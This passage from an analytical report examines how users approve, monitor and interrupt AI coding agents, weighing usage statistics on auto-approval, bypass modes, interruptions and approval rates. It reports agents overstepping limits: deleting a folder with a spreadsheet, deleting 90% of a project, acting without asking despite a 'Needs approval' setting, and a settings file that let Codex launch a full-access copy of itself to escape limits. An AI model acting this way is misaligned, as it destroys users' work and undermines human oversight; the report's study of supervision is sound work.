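Whether newcomers check what they approve is much less certain. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. If newcomers do no better, a user who switches to automatic approval loses a check that would have stopped about 14 in 100 dangerous commands. Watching the agent would make up for that if it let the user stop as many.

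A user who is watching can stop slow errors but not an instant deletion, so the two would be different dangers. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues mostly intervened over slow errors. They stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command, though such commands may be rare. But 65% wanted the agent to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, so many apparently don't want to depend on noticing those moments themselves.

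The main disagreement is whether experienced users make up for the checks they skip. Anthropic thinks they move from approving actions to monitoring the agent. In its view, newcomers seldom need to interrupt because they approve each step first, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action. It also sells the agent, which such a requirement would make slower to use.

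Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, offer some independent support. They observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, and found that they kept control of their agents. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type tested. So they did not compensate by reading the remaining prompts more carefully, though they may still have watched the agent more closely.

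### What an interruption can mean

An interruption shows only that the user was present at that moment. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who interrupts one that short has probably been at the screen throughout, but a user who interrupts a 40-minute turn may have been away for most of it.

People can also watch an agent without interrupting it. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports interviews with users of VibeTrace, a tool that displays a coding agent's trace. The users looked up the relevant part of the trace when they had a question, rather than following the whole run. One liked being able to ask about the current state "without having to stop it".

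Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Only the first group resembles catching an error, and it includes cases in which the user remembered something they had left out of the original request.

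Anthropic reports these reasons for all users combined. Interruptions that supply context or corrections rise from 1.6 to 2.9 per 100 turns if the mix of reasons is the same at every level of experience, but stay at 1.6 if impatience accounts for the whole increase in interruptions.

Harder tasks could also explain the increase in interruptions, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. Users interrupt more when a task is complex, so a person who takes on harder work will interrupt more often even without becoming more watchful.

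Longer turns offer more occasions to interrupt. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, a prompt led to about five actions when Claude rated the user a novice at the task, and about 12 when it rated the user an expert. If new accounts behave like the novices and experienced accounts like the experts, new users interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times, even though experienced users interrupt more often per turn. But some of the difference in turn length comes from the kind of work experts do. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, among other things, Anthropic found that each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% more actions, or about 41% in total. With that smaller difference, experienced users would interrupt more often per action as well. Whether they interrupt more or less often per action than new users therefore depends on how much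 longer their turns are.

A simple calculation shows how much of the rise the move from approving to monitoring could explain by itself. Let *a* be the percentage of turns that users interrupt in fully auto-approved sessions and *m* the percentage in all other sessions, and suppose that neither changes with experience. If both kinds of session have equally many turns, then

0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5 for newcomers, and 0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9 for experienced users.

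The solution is *a* = 21 and *m* = 1, so users would have to interrupt about one turn in five when they auto-approve everything and one in a hundred when they don't. Anthropic could check this by publishing the interruption rate for each kind of session. If the gap is smaller, something else must also be raising the rate, such as harder tasks, longer turns, impatience or sharper judgement.

An interruption rate of 9% still leaves 91 of every 100 turns uninterrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites the same figures as evidence that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Most corrections seem to come after the turn ends. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of the time but objected to or corrected the agent's work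 after about 46% of prompts. A user who waits until a turn ends and then asks for corrections may be checking more carefully than one who interrupts.

The interruption rate in *SWE-chat* also did not reflect the quality of the code. People interrupted about as often when they wrote part of the code themselves as when they left all of it to the agent. But a program that scans code for security flaws found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote everything, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing. The projects may have differed in other ways.

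The heaviest users may not be able to watch everything their agents do. According to Cursor, which sells a coding agent, 86.6% of its most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of moderately heavy users. Someone running three agents can only glance at each one, because they cannot follow all three traces at once. If Claude Code's users work the same way, those with 750 sessions are the least likely to be monitoring closely.

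Researchers also read low interruption rates as good news. Yang, in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, reports that users stopped Perplexity's agent, Computer, at least once in 3.7% of sessions, about as often as they stopped Perplexity's much quicker search product. Yang takes this as a sign that people largely trust the agent to finish, whereas Anthropic takes a rising rate as a sign that people are monitoring. Both could be right, but either interpretation needs other evidence, because high and low rates are both being read as favourable.

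### Four reasons the share of automatic approval could rise

Anthropic describes the rise in auto-approval as gradual and thinks it suggests a steady accumulation of trust. But the average across all users would rise smoothly even if each user switched to full auto-approval overnight, some after 30 sessions and others after 300. Anthropic also smoothed the curve with LOWESS, a method that fits a short line around each point and gives the nearest data the most weight, which softens any sudden jump left in the average.

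One possible explanation is **growing trust**, meaning that people auto-approve more because they have come to expect good results. In the survey *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), respondents who used agents more were more willing to accept risk for a larger payoff and more likely to say that they often trusted the agent more than themselves. But people can also turn on auto-approval because they are tired of being asked, and they may trust the agent no more than before. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that repeatedly clicking "approve" leads people to stop paying close attention.

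**Learning the settings** could produce the same curve without any change in attitude. During the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so newcomers who didn't want prompts first had to find out how to turn them off. Anthropic accepts that this may explain part of the rise. New sessions on several plans now start in auto mode, so newcomers who distrust the agent have to find out how to turn the prompts back on, and the curve could look quite different today.

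**Changing tasks** might matter if people move on to work in which a bad action does less harm. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. These figures cover all users together, so some of the change may come from new kinds of customer. Wu and colleagues found that the type of work made little difference to how much autonomy developers said they gave. Differences between 11 activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1% of the variation, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Most of the remaining variation could come from developers varying their approach between activities, or from measurement error. Categories as broad as "testing" may also hide differences in risk, since one test might run on a copy of the data and another on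 the original.

**Selective survival** could explain the rise in automatic approval even if no user changed their behaviour. People who dislike answering prompts, or who distrust the agent too much to let it work alone, may stop using the product sooner. The people left after several hundred sessions would then be those who had auto-approved from the start.

Take 1,000 invented newcomers with equally many sessions each. Two hundred always auto-approve and 800 never do.

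| | Newcomers | Still using the agent later |
|---|---|---|
| Always auto-approve | 200 | 120 |
| Never auto-approve | 800 | 180 |
| All users | 1,000 | 300 |
| Share that auto-approves | 20% | 40% |

The share doubles from 20% to 40% even though nobody changes a setting. This requires people who auto-approve to be about 2.7 times as likely to stay as the others (60% against 22.5%). That is a large difference, but a smaller one could still explain part of the rise. If people who auto-approve were 1.5 times as likely to stay, the share would reach 27%, and changes in behaviour would have to account for the other 13 percentage points.

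This can happen even if nobody quits. Someone who never stops to answer a prompt can get through more sessions in a week. No account in the study was more than five months old, so such a person was more likely to reach 750 sessions before the study ended. A slower user who approved each action by hand would have contributed only to the earlier part of the curve, even if they used Claude Code every day.

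This kind of selection has already affected research on developers. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that its productivity experiments produced a biased estimate because some developers who were unwilling to work without AI did not take part.

Wu and colleagues found that developers differ greatly from one another. This is compatible with selective survival, which requires lasting differences between people. But each developer answered only once, so the finding doesn't prove that those differences were there from the beginning.

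Anthropic could check whether users changed, or whether those who auto-approved less were just more likely to quit, by looking at the first 50 sessions of accounts that reached 750. In the invented example, these accounts would already have auto-approved 40% of their early sessions. If they had started at 20% like everyone else, their behavior changed. Anthropic has the data for this comparison because it can link an account's sessions. The comparison would not show why people changed. To study that, researchers could show a random half of new users how the approval settings work and see whether any gap in auto-approval between the two halves lasts.

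### Trust and justified trust

Users trust an agent when they let it act unchecked because they expect it to do well. Their trust is justified if the agent is reliable at that kind of action and they have good reason to think so. Usage records can show people acting as though they trust an agent, but not whether it deserves their trust.

Two users can approve the same share of actions automatically but see different numbers of bad ones. In a hypothetical example, each user receives 100 edits, one of them bad, and 100 deletions, ten of them bad. Each reads half of the 200 actions and approves the rest automatically. The first reads 50 edits and 50 deletions and can expect to see 5.5 of the 11 bad actions. The second reads 10 edits and 90 deletions and can expect to see 9.1, because most of the actions this user approves automatically are edits, where the agent is more reliable.

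To find out whether experienced users' trust is justified, researchers need to know how often the agent makes mistakes on each kind of action, from a source other than the users' own complaints. Researchers can then follow the same users as they gain experience. If the trust is justified, users should check less where mistakes are rare or do little harm, and keep checking elsewhere. They should also start checking again if an update makes the agent worse at something.

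Experience alone may not teach people when an agent needs checking. A user who has seen 50 deletions go well has some reason for confidence, but the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%. Users also notice fewer errors when they check less, so an agent may seem to improve when it hasn't. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants with more experience using agents did not fix more hidden defects.

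In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy in planning, architecture or security work also approved all seven types of action without close review more often, including reading passwords and running destructive commands. This looks more like a general habit than a judgement about where the agent is reliable. However, the survey did not measure how reliable each developer's agent was, so some developers may have had good reason to review less closely.

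A 2025 study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago examined professional experience rather than experience with an agent. It drew on records from 1,000 organisations that used Cursor. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, users with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. If the 6% is relative, that means accepting, for example, 53 of 100 changes instead of 50. The difference remained after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a person types, less experienced users accepted more.

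Experienced developers may accept more of the agent's code because they get better code. They were slightly more likely to plan with the agent before asking for code, and people who planned first accepted more of what it wrote. Their higher acceptance rate would then reflect justified trust or good preparation. But designers also accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and few designers can judge code better than an engineer. A high acceptance rate may therefore reflect either skill at getting good code or an inability to recognise bad code.

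Sarkar's other results offer some reassurance about quality. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that 24 organisations using the agent merged 39% more changes than eight comparable ones without it, and did not reverse significantly more of them in the short run. This compares organisations, so it can't show whether their experienced developers were right to accept more. The reversals also exclude any faults that nobody has found yet.

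Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 comes closer to a test because it connects the decisions users delegate with the outcome of the work. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who made each one. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

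Permission prompts mostly concern execution. A user who auto-approves may therefore be giving up a say in decisions she was already leaving to the agent, while still deciding what it should do. This division of labour is sensible as long as the execution contains no surprises. The shop developer kept control of the plan, which included removing the old folder. The spreadsheet was lost because neither she nor the agent considered what to do with the folder's contents.

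Users with more expertise in a task delegated more, setting off longer chains of actions. Their sessions also more often met Anthropic's strictest test of success, which requires firm evidence such as passing tests or committed code. Novices met it in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices recovered and met the test 4% of the time, and experts 15%. If people delegate more where they know more, and the work then succeeds more often, their trust has some basis.

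Claude rated users' expertise partly by what they asked it to verify and by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so people who checked well were more likely to be rated as experts. This weakens the evidence. The rating also applies to one task at a time, so an engineer rated as an expert on one task can be rated as a novice on the next if it uses an unfamiliar programming language. A count of 750 sessions would not show whether she was an expert or a novice at a given task. The shop developer's session ended with passing tests and a commit, so those would not reveal every loss either.

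## When users switch approval off

Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but automatic approval covers several settings. One lets an agent run a project's tests without asking, while another lets it delete almost anything on the computer. The protection users lose by turning off prompts depends on which setting they choose and what the agent can access.

### Ways to stop the prompts

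Users can turn off approval prompts for one kind of command at a time. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, users can choose "don't ask again" for commands of that kind. They can also write standing rules in a settings file. The rule `Bash(npm test)` lets the agent run a project's tests without asking (Bash is the program that runs the shell commands), and `Bash(python:*)` lets it run any command that starts with `python`.

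The Python rule permits much more than it appears to, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs. If the shop developer had this rule, she would still see a prompt for `rm -r reports_old`, but the agent could delete the same folder with a short Python script without a prompt.

Bypass mode switches off permission prompts and, with a few exceptions, puts no other check in their place. Claude Code, for example, still prompts before commands that would delete the user's whole home directory, and rules that forbid a command still apply. The deletion of `reports_old` would run without a prompt. Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only in isolated environments. Claude Code shows a warning the first time, but not in later sessions once the user has accepted it. A separate mode, `dontAsk`, refuses every action that would otherwise need a prompt,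 and is easy to confuse with the "don't ask again" option.

Isolation limits what a command can reach, whether or not anyone approves it. A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a command may use. A container is a separate environment with its own files, which the user can delete afterwards. Automated reviewers such as auto mode decide for the user whether a command may run.

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor all offer versions of these settings, but they have different defaults.

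| What the user wants | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts for one kind of command | "Don't ask again", or a rule | "Don't ask again", or a rule | A list of allowed actions |
| A boundary around what commands can reach | Optional sandbox | Sandbox on by default | Sandbox for shell commands, optional in one mode |
| No prompts and no boundary | Bypass mode | Full access | Run Everything |
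| An automated reviewer | Auto mode, on by default | Auto-review, off by default | Auto-review, on by default |

Codex has one setting for what the agent can access and another for when it must ask for approval. OpenAI lets users combine "never ask" with any sandbox, including one in which the agent can only read files. With that combination, the agent can't change anything, even though it never asks for approval. Full access, which users can also select with the option `--yolo`, removes both the sandbox and the prompts. If researchers asked Codex users only whether they had turned approval off, they would put users of these two configurations in the same group.

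The products also differ in how much effort it takes to stop the prompts. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its guide to permissions, recommends starting most tasks with approval requests on. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users have to enable automated review or full access in the settings before either appears in the menu. Cursor, by contrast, deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode in version 3.5 and made its automated reviewer the default in version 3.6.

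Even when users leave approval on, an agent may act without asking. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had set that permission to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions for the browser. It opened Gmail there freely, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so outside that mode.

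### How many people do it

Anthropic published three figures for Claude Code as of June 2026, two months before it made auto mode the default.

| What Anthropic counted | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

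Many of the rules were broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent. The wording suggests that these are shares of all active command-line users, in which case 1.5% had only narrow rules. If they are shares of users who had written a rule, just under half of that group had a broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

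The three figures add up to 136.5%, so they clearly overlap. The same person can write a rule for Python, click "don't ask again" for another command, and start the next session in bypass mode. If the first two figures, 49.5% and 62%, describe the same group of users, they add up to 111.5%, so between 11.5% and 49.5% of users appear in both. The share of users who had done at least one of these things is therefore between 62% and 100%.

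The 25% can't be added to the other figures because it is a share of sessions. If 10 users run 30 sessions each, always in bypass mode, and 90 users run 10 sessions each, never in bypass mode, then 300 of 1,200 sessions, or 25%, start in bypass mode, although only 10% of users ever choose it. The figure would also be 25% if everyone ran the same number of sessions and half of all users started half of theirs in bypass mode.

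The 62% figure is the hardest to interpret because it includes both users who once turned off prompts for a harmless test command and users who bypass all prompts every day. Anthropic doesn't say how many did each, or over what period.

Rules that allow commands have no effect in bypass mode, where the commands would run anyway. The 25% figure covers only the mode in which sessions started. A user can leave bypass mode partway through a session, or switch to it later if she made it available at the start.

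These figures suit Anthropic's case for auto mode, but OpenAI, its main competitor, found something similar among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run without approval. One settings file let Codex start another copy of itself with full access, which made any other limit in the file easy to escape.

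### Why they do it

The most obvious reason users switch approval off is the number of prompts. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who said that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster", and who sometimes bypassed permissions from the start. Another said there was no way to go through all the requests. In the survey that followed, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Someone who already approves by default saves many clicks by switching the prompts off and gives up very little checking.

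Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept certain commands, passwords or sensitive code off limits. Of the survey respondents, 22% refused to give blanket approval because they preferred to decide each time.

Long tasks are another reason to switch approval off. A developer who wants an agent to work through the night can't answer prompts while she sleeps, even if she is willing to read them during the day. Trębacz and colleagues also mention that approval requests often make long background sessions impossible.

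Sandboxes are meant to reduce approval prompts safely, but they can lead people to use bypass mode instead. According to Anthropic, a sandbox takes work to maintain because users have to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network break the isolation. Bypass mode needs no maintenance, so a developer whose tests fail inside the sandbox may turn off all protection to get one command to work.

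*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents mishandling files. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults, and about two thirds involved Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

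The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and checked its work. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a proper decision. These add up to 111, so about six reports involved both problems.

A prompt to approve `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the script do whatever it contains. In another case, a user asked Codex to change some text in one file. The prompt showed a dense line of shell code and included an option to turn off future prompts for `sed -i`, a command that rewrites text inside files. With one keystroke, the user would have approved many later edits as well.

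Approval prompts that don't reveal the danger are seldom worth reading, so a user might reasonably switch them off even if she cares a great deal about her files. But a permission can stay in effect after the task that made it seem sensible is finished. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 80 reports aren't enough to establish whether automatic approval makes accidents more likely. They make up 28% of the collection, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode, but this doesn't mean that bypass mode adds little risk. The reports cover several products and a longer period, and the people who posted them may not be typical. Someone who loses files after ignoring a warning, for example, may be too embarrassed to report it. To compare the risks, researchers would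 need the rate of accidents per session with and without automatic approval, on similar tasks.

Zhong and colleagues say users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. That fits what interviewees told Salerno and colleagues, but reports of accidents are seldom good evidence of motives. Zhong and colleagues were also proposing a new file system that would replace many prompts, so they had some interest in showing that prompts work badly. The interviews and survey are better evidence of why people switch approval off, although they rely on self-reports.

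### Does "approval off" mean "unsupervised"?

People still supervise some, but not all, sessions that run without approval prompts, as three versions of the shop developer's task illustrate. In each, she runs Claude Code in bypass mode.

She copies the project, including the spreadsheet, into a disposable container with no internet access and no passwords, starts the agent and goes to lunch. The agent deletes the folder with the spreadsheet while nobody is watching, but the original is safe outside the container. When she returns, she can decide which code changes to bring into the real project.

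The container protects only what is outside it. If she had given it direct access to her real project folder, the deletion would have been just as permanent as before. OpenAI also warns that when Codex runs with full access in a container, a malicious project can steal anything in that container, including the credentials Codex uses.

In a watched session, the user runs the agent on her own computer and follows the trace, ready to interrupt. The agent doesn't ask for her approval, but the session is still supervised because she can see what it does and step in. She would still be too late to save the spreadsheet, but she could stop a mistake that unfolded more slowly.

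In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents as they worked, while 40% said they let agents run with little monitoring. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 10 of the 107 respondents must have reported both. They presumably watch some tasks and not others, so knowing who ran a session and which approval setting they used isn't enough to tell whether it was supervised. Watching may also be harder without permission prompts. One interviewee found individual prompts easy to understand but, after bypassing them, was no longer sure what the agent was doing.

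**An overnight run on a production machine.** She starts the agent on the computer that runs the shop's live website and goes to bed. Nobody will see a mistake until morning, and by then customers may have placed orders against a damaged database. Here the inference is correct. Rules that forbid certain commands could still limit the damage, but nobody would be watching for mistakes. Claude Code would deny an attempt to delete the home directory if nobody answered the prompt within two minutes, but a command that deleted the customers' orders from the database would run.

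Anthropic's 25% would include all three sessions without distinguishing between them. If everyone followed Anthropic's advice, nearly all the sessions in that figure would resemble the one in the container. The survey somewhat supports this, since most respondents were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. But the accident reports suggest that many agents run with much wider access. Of the reports that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files or secrets outside the project. However, some users in these reports had approved the actions by hand, so the reports can't show how often people use bypass mode without isolation.

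### What the new default does to later figures

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automated reviewer as a research preview that developers had to switch on. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, with some exceptions.

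A jump in sessions without manual approval after 14 August would be weak evidence that people trusted the agent more, because users who see no prompts may never have opened the settings. The same caution applies to Cursor's reviewer, but less to Codex's, which users still have to choose.

The mix of people in Manual mode has also changed. Suppose 100 users each receive the same number of prompts, and 20 of them read 80% of their prompts while the other 80 read 20%. On average, the 100 users read 32% of their prompts. If the 20 careful readers choose Manual mode after the default changes and everyone else stays in auto mode, the average in Manual mode rises to 80%, although nobody reads more carefully than before.

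Claude Code keeps a default mode that the user has already chosen, though it may ask once whether they want to switch. Some people will still be in Manual mode because they set it long ago or because their organisation has turned auto mode off. Others will still start in bypass mode because they set it long ago, so the new default doesn't necessarily reach the people who had removed the most protection.

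Counts of standing rules will also be harder to interpret. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as the one for Python, but leaves them in the settings file so that they apply again when the user changes mode. A count based on these files will therefore include permissions that have no effect in most of that user's sessions. New users who rarely see a prompt also have little reason to write a rule, and that alone could lower the 49.5%.

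Making auto mode the default also affects comparisons between modes. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode delivered about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Those users had chosen auto mode, and people with a lot of work to hand over had the most to gain from it. The group now also includes people who accepted the default, so the difference could shrink even if auto mode works as well as before.

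Auto mode also changes which prompts users see. Most routine requests, which made up the bulk of the old prompts, no longer reach them. Claude Code still asks when a user's rule requires it, when a command would delete a critical folder, and the first time the agent reads files outside its working folders. It also resumes asking for approval after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

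In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI would have led to a prompt under manual approval. With the automated reviewer, only three did, all of them after the reviewer had refused an action. People may well refuse a larger share of those three than of the original 720, but that wouldn't mean they had become more careful, because the approval rates before and after the change cover different sets of requests.

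The change of default could still help researchers, because Anthropic made it on different dates for different plans. Researchers could compare Pro users, who got the new default in August, with Enterprise users, who got it later. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways, any gap that opened between them before Enterprise users got the new default would be an estimate of its effect. Researchers would have to measure something users do in both modes, such as interrupting the agent or correcting its work, because most of the prompts appear in only one mode.

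## What usage records can and cannot show about checking

The best-known figure about checking in real use is the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve. Anthropic reported 93% in March 2026, in an account of how it built auto mode, and 97% in August, in the article that announced auto mode as the new default. In the August article, Anthropic took the high rate to mean that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but users who read every command carefully would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless.

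### What an approval rate of 97% implies

Suppose users refuse a share *r* of their prompts. Some refusals stop bad actions and others stop acceptable ones, so

*r* = *b·h* + (1 − *b*)·*f*,

where *b* is the base rate of bad actions, *h* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Usage records give *r*, here 3%, but none of the other three.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 prompts, ten (0.1%) are for bad actions, and users refuse 300. If they catch all ten bad actions, the other 290 refusals fall on the 9,990 acceptable ones, a false alarm rate of 2.9%. If they catch none, all 300 refusals fall on acceptable actions, and the false alarm rate is 3.0%. Anthropic would have to know the false alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point to tell perfect checking from no checking.

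At least 290 of the 300 refusals in this example block actions that were not bad. In those cases, the user may have thought of a better approach or wanted to run the command herself. Someone who refused only the ten bad actions would approve 99.9% of prompts, so better checking could raise the approval rate.

The equation sets an upper limit on the catch rate. Refused bad actions can't outnumber all refused actions, so *b·h* can't exceed *r*, and the catch rate can't exceed *r/b*. This limit is only useful when bad actions are more common than refusals.

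| Share of actions that are bad | Highest possible catch rate at 97% approval | Highest possible catch rate at 93% approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 39%, as in Yan's simulated day | 8% | 18% |

How common bad actions are depends on what counts as bad. Plainly dangerous commands are probably much rarer than the 3% of actions that users reject, so the approval rate is consistent with users catching all of them. If "bad" includes every edit the user didn't want, 10% of actions could plausibly be bad, and users would then stop at most 30% of those at the prompt. But users can still correct an unwanted edit afterwards, so this limit mostly applies to actions that do little harm if approved by mistake.

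Records of automated reviewers have the same problem. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked an action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The blocks at Gusto could therefore be mostly false alarms, mostly justified, or any mixture of the two.

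### Why the rate can move when checking does not

Between March and August, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or the users who most disliked prompts may have switched from manual approval to auto mode.

Standing rules also change the approval rate. Suppose a user refuses three of 100 prompts, then writes a rule that eliminates 60 prompts for harmless commands. She now refuses three of 40, so her approval rate drops from 97% to 92.5%, although she judges each command as before. Such rules were spreading in 2026, which should have lowered the approval rate if users applied them mostly to harmless commands. The published rate rose, so something else must have outweighed their effect, unless Anthropic counted differently the second time.

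Even in an experiment, approval rates are hard to compare when people see different prompts. Yan found that participants approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw when they were asked about every action, but 67% when they had set rules in advance. The second group saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask", not for those they had set to "never", and the missing prompts may have been the ones they were most likely to refuse. Yan therefore doesn't conclude that setting rules made people more willing to approve.

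An approval rate averaged over prompts can also misrepresent most users, because a few people may answer most of the prompts. For example, if a tenth of users answer 80% of all prompts and approve 99.5% of them, while the rest approve 87% of theirs, the overall approval rate is 97%.

Usage records also depend on what the product counts as a decision. The logs that organisations can export from Claude Code record a prompt that the user dismisses without answering as a refusal. When a user chooses "don't ask again" in an interactive session, the logs show one approval by the user and attribute later commands of that kind to the configuration. In non-interactive sessions, they attribute every later matching command to the user.

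A developer who approves nine of ten prompts has an approval rate of 90%. If one of those approvals was permanent and 500 later commands matched it, a log that also counted the automatic approvals would show 509 approvals out of 510, or 99.8%.

Software updates can also change the count. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded some failed permission requests as user refusals, but it now records them as automatic decisions. An organisation that installed the update could see recorded refusals fall even if its developers behaved as before. Anthropic does not explain in either article how it counted such cases for the 93% and 97% figures.

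The logs are still useful for establishing who authorised an action. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent, points out that an organisation can use them to prove that every shell command had either a matching rule or "an explicit human click". That may be what an auditor needs, but a researcher studying checking needs to know what happened before the click.

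### Response times

Anthropic lets organisations record how long a prompt waits for an answer. A very short wait can show that someone didn't read the whole command after it appeared. At four words a second, a 40-word command takes ten seconds to read, so someone who approves it after one second hasn't read all of it in that time. They may have recognised it, though. A developer who has run the same test command 50 times doesn't need to read it again.

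Long waits are harder to interpret because the user may not have been watching. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Eleven said they switched to other work while the agent ran, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Ten also said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. The same person can do both, so a user might have spent a two-minute wait studying the agent's work or reading messages.

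Average response times are even harder to interpret than individual ones. If a developer answers nine prompts in two seconds each and the tenth after a ten-minute break, her average is just over a minute. Her median of two seconds is more typical, but it doesn't show whether she recognized the requests or wasn't paying attention.

Reading a prompt for a long time also doesn't guarantee that the user learns anything. Someone could read the `python3 setup.py` prompt that Zhong and colleagues describe for a minute and still not know what the script will do.

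To find out what response times mean, researchers could record volunteers' screens or eye movements and compare the recordings with the logged times. They could also show people proposals with a known error and see whether people catch the error more often when they respond more slowly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposed standard for documenting how far a financial firm can rely on an agent, lists response times, edits and rejections as evidence that human approval is more than a formality. It also calls for sampled reviews and for test proposals containing a material error, which the system blocks before they take effect. If approval turns out to be a formality, the standard treats the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

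### Interruptions and rejected plans

As the February 2026 figures showed, users can interrupt an agent because they are impatient or have changed their minds, as well as because they noticed an error. What the user did next often shows the reason. In one session in *SWE-chat*, a user asked for an update to a README file, and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word. This user clearly caught an error, but a count of interruptions treats the case the same as one where the user got tired of waiting.

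Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single prompts. Anthropic infers from this that people scrutinise plans more. Anyone who sends a plan back with instructions has presumably read at least some of it, so the 39% figure is decent evidence that users don't approve everything unread.

Rejecting a plan differs from refusing a command because it is also the ordinary way to ask for a revision. Anthropic gives users two main ways to approve a plan and one to send it back, labelled "No, keep planning". A user who sends back two drafts and approves the third has rejected 67% of her plans, perhaps without finding any dangerous step. Another user might open the plan in a text editor, rewrite half of it and then approve it. She has checked it more thoroughly than most users, but a log of decisions may show only that she approved it.

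A plan also contains many decisions. If it has 16, and a user objects to each with the same 3% probability as to a single command, she will object to at least one of them in 39% of plans. The number of decisions alone could therefore explain the whole difference between 39% and 3%, even if she paid no more attention to each line of the plan than to a command. This probably isn't the full explanation, because real objections aren't independent and some plans are much shorter, but the gap still doesn't show that users are thirteen times as careful with plans as with commands.

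People who use plan mode often choose it because they want a say in how the agent does the work, and they might also refuse more commands than average. Comparing how the same users respond to plans and to command prompts would remove that difference. Researchers could then read a sample of the requested changes to see how many corrected a mistake and how many asked for something new.

### Opened diffs and later edits

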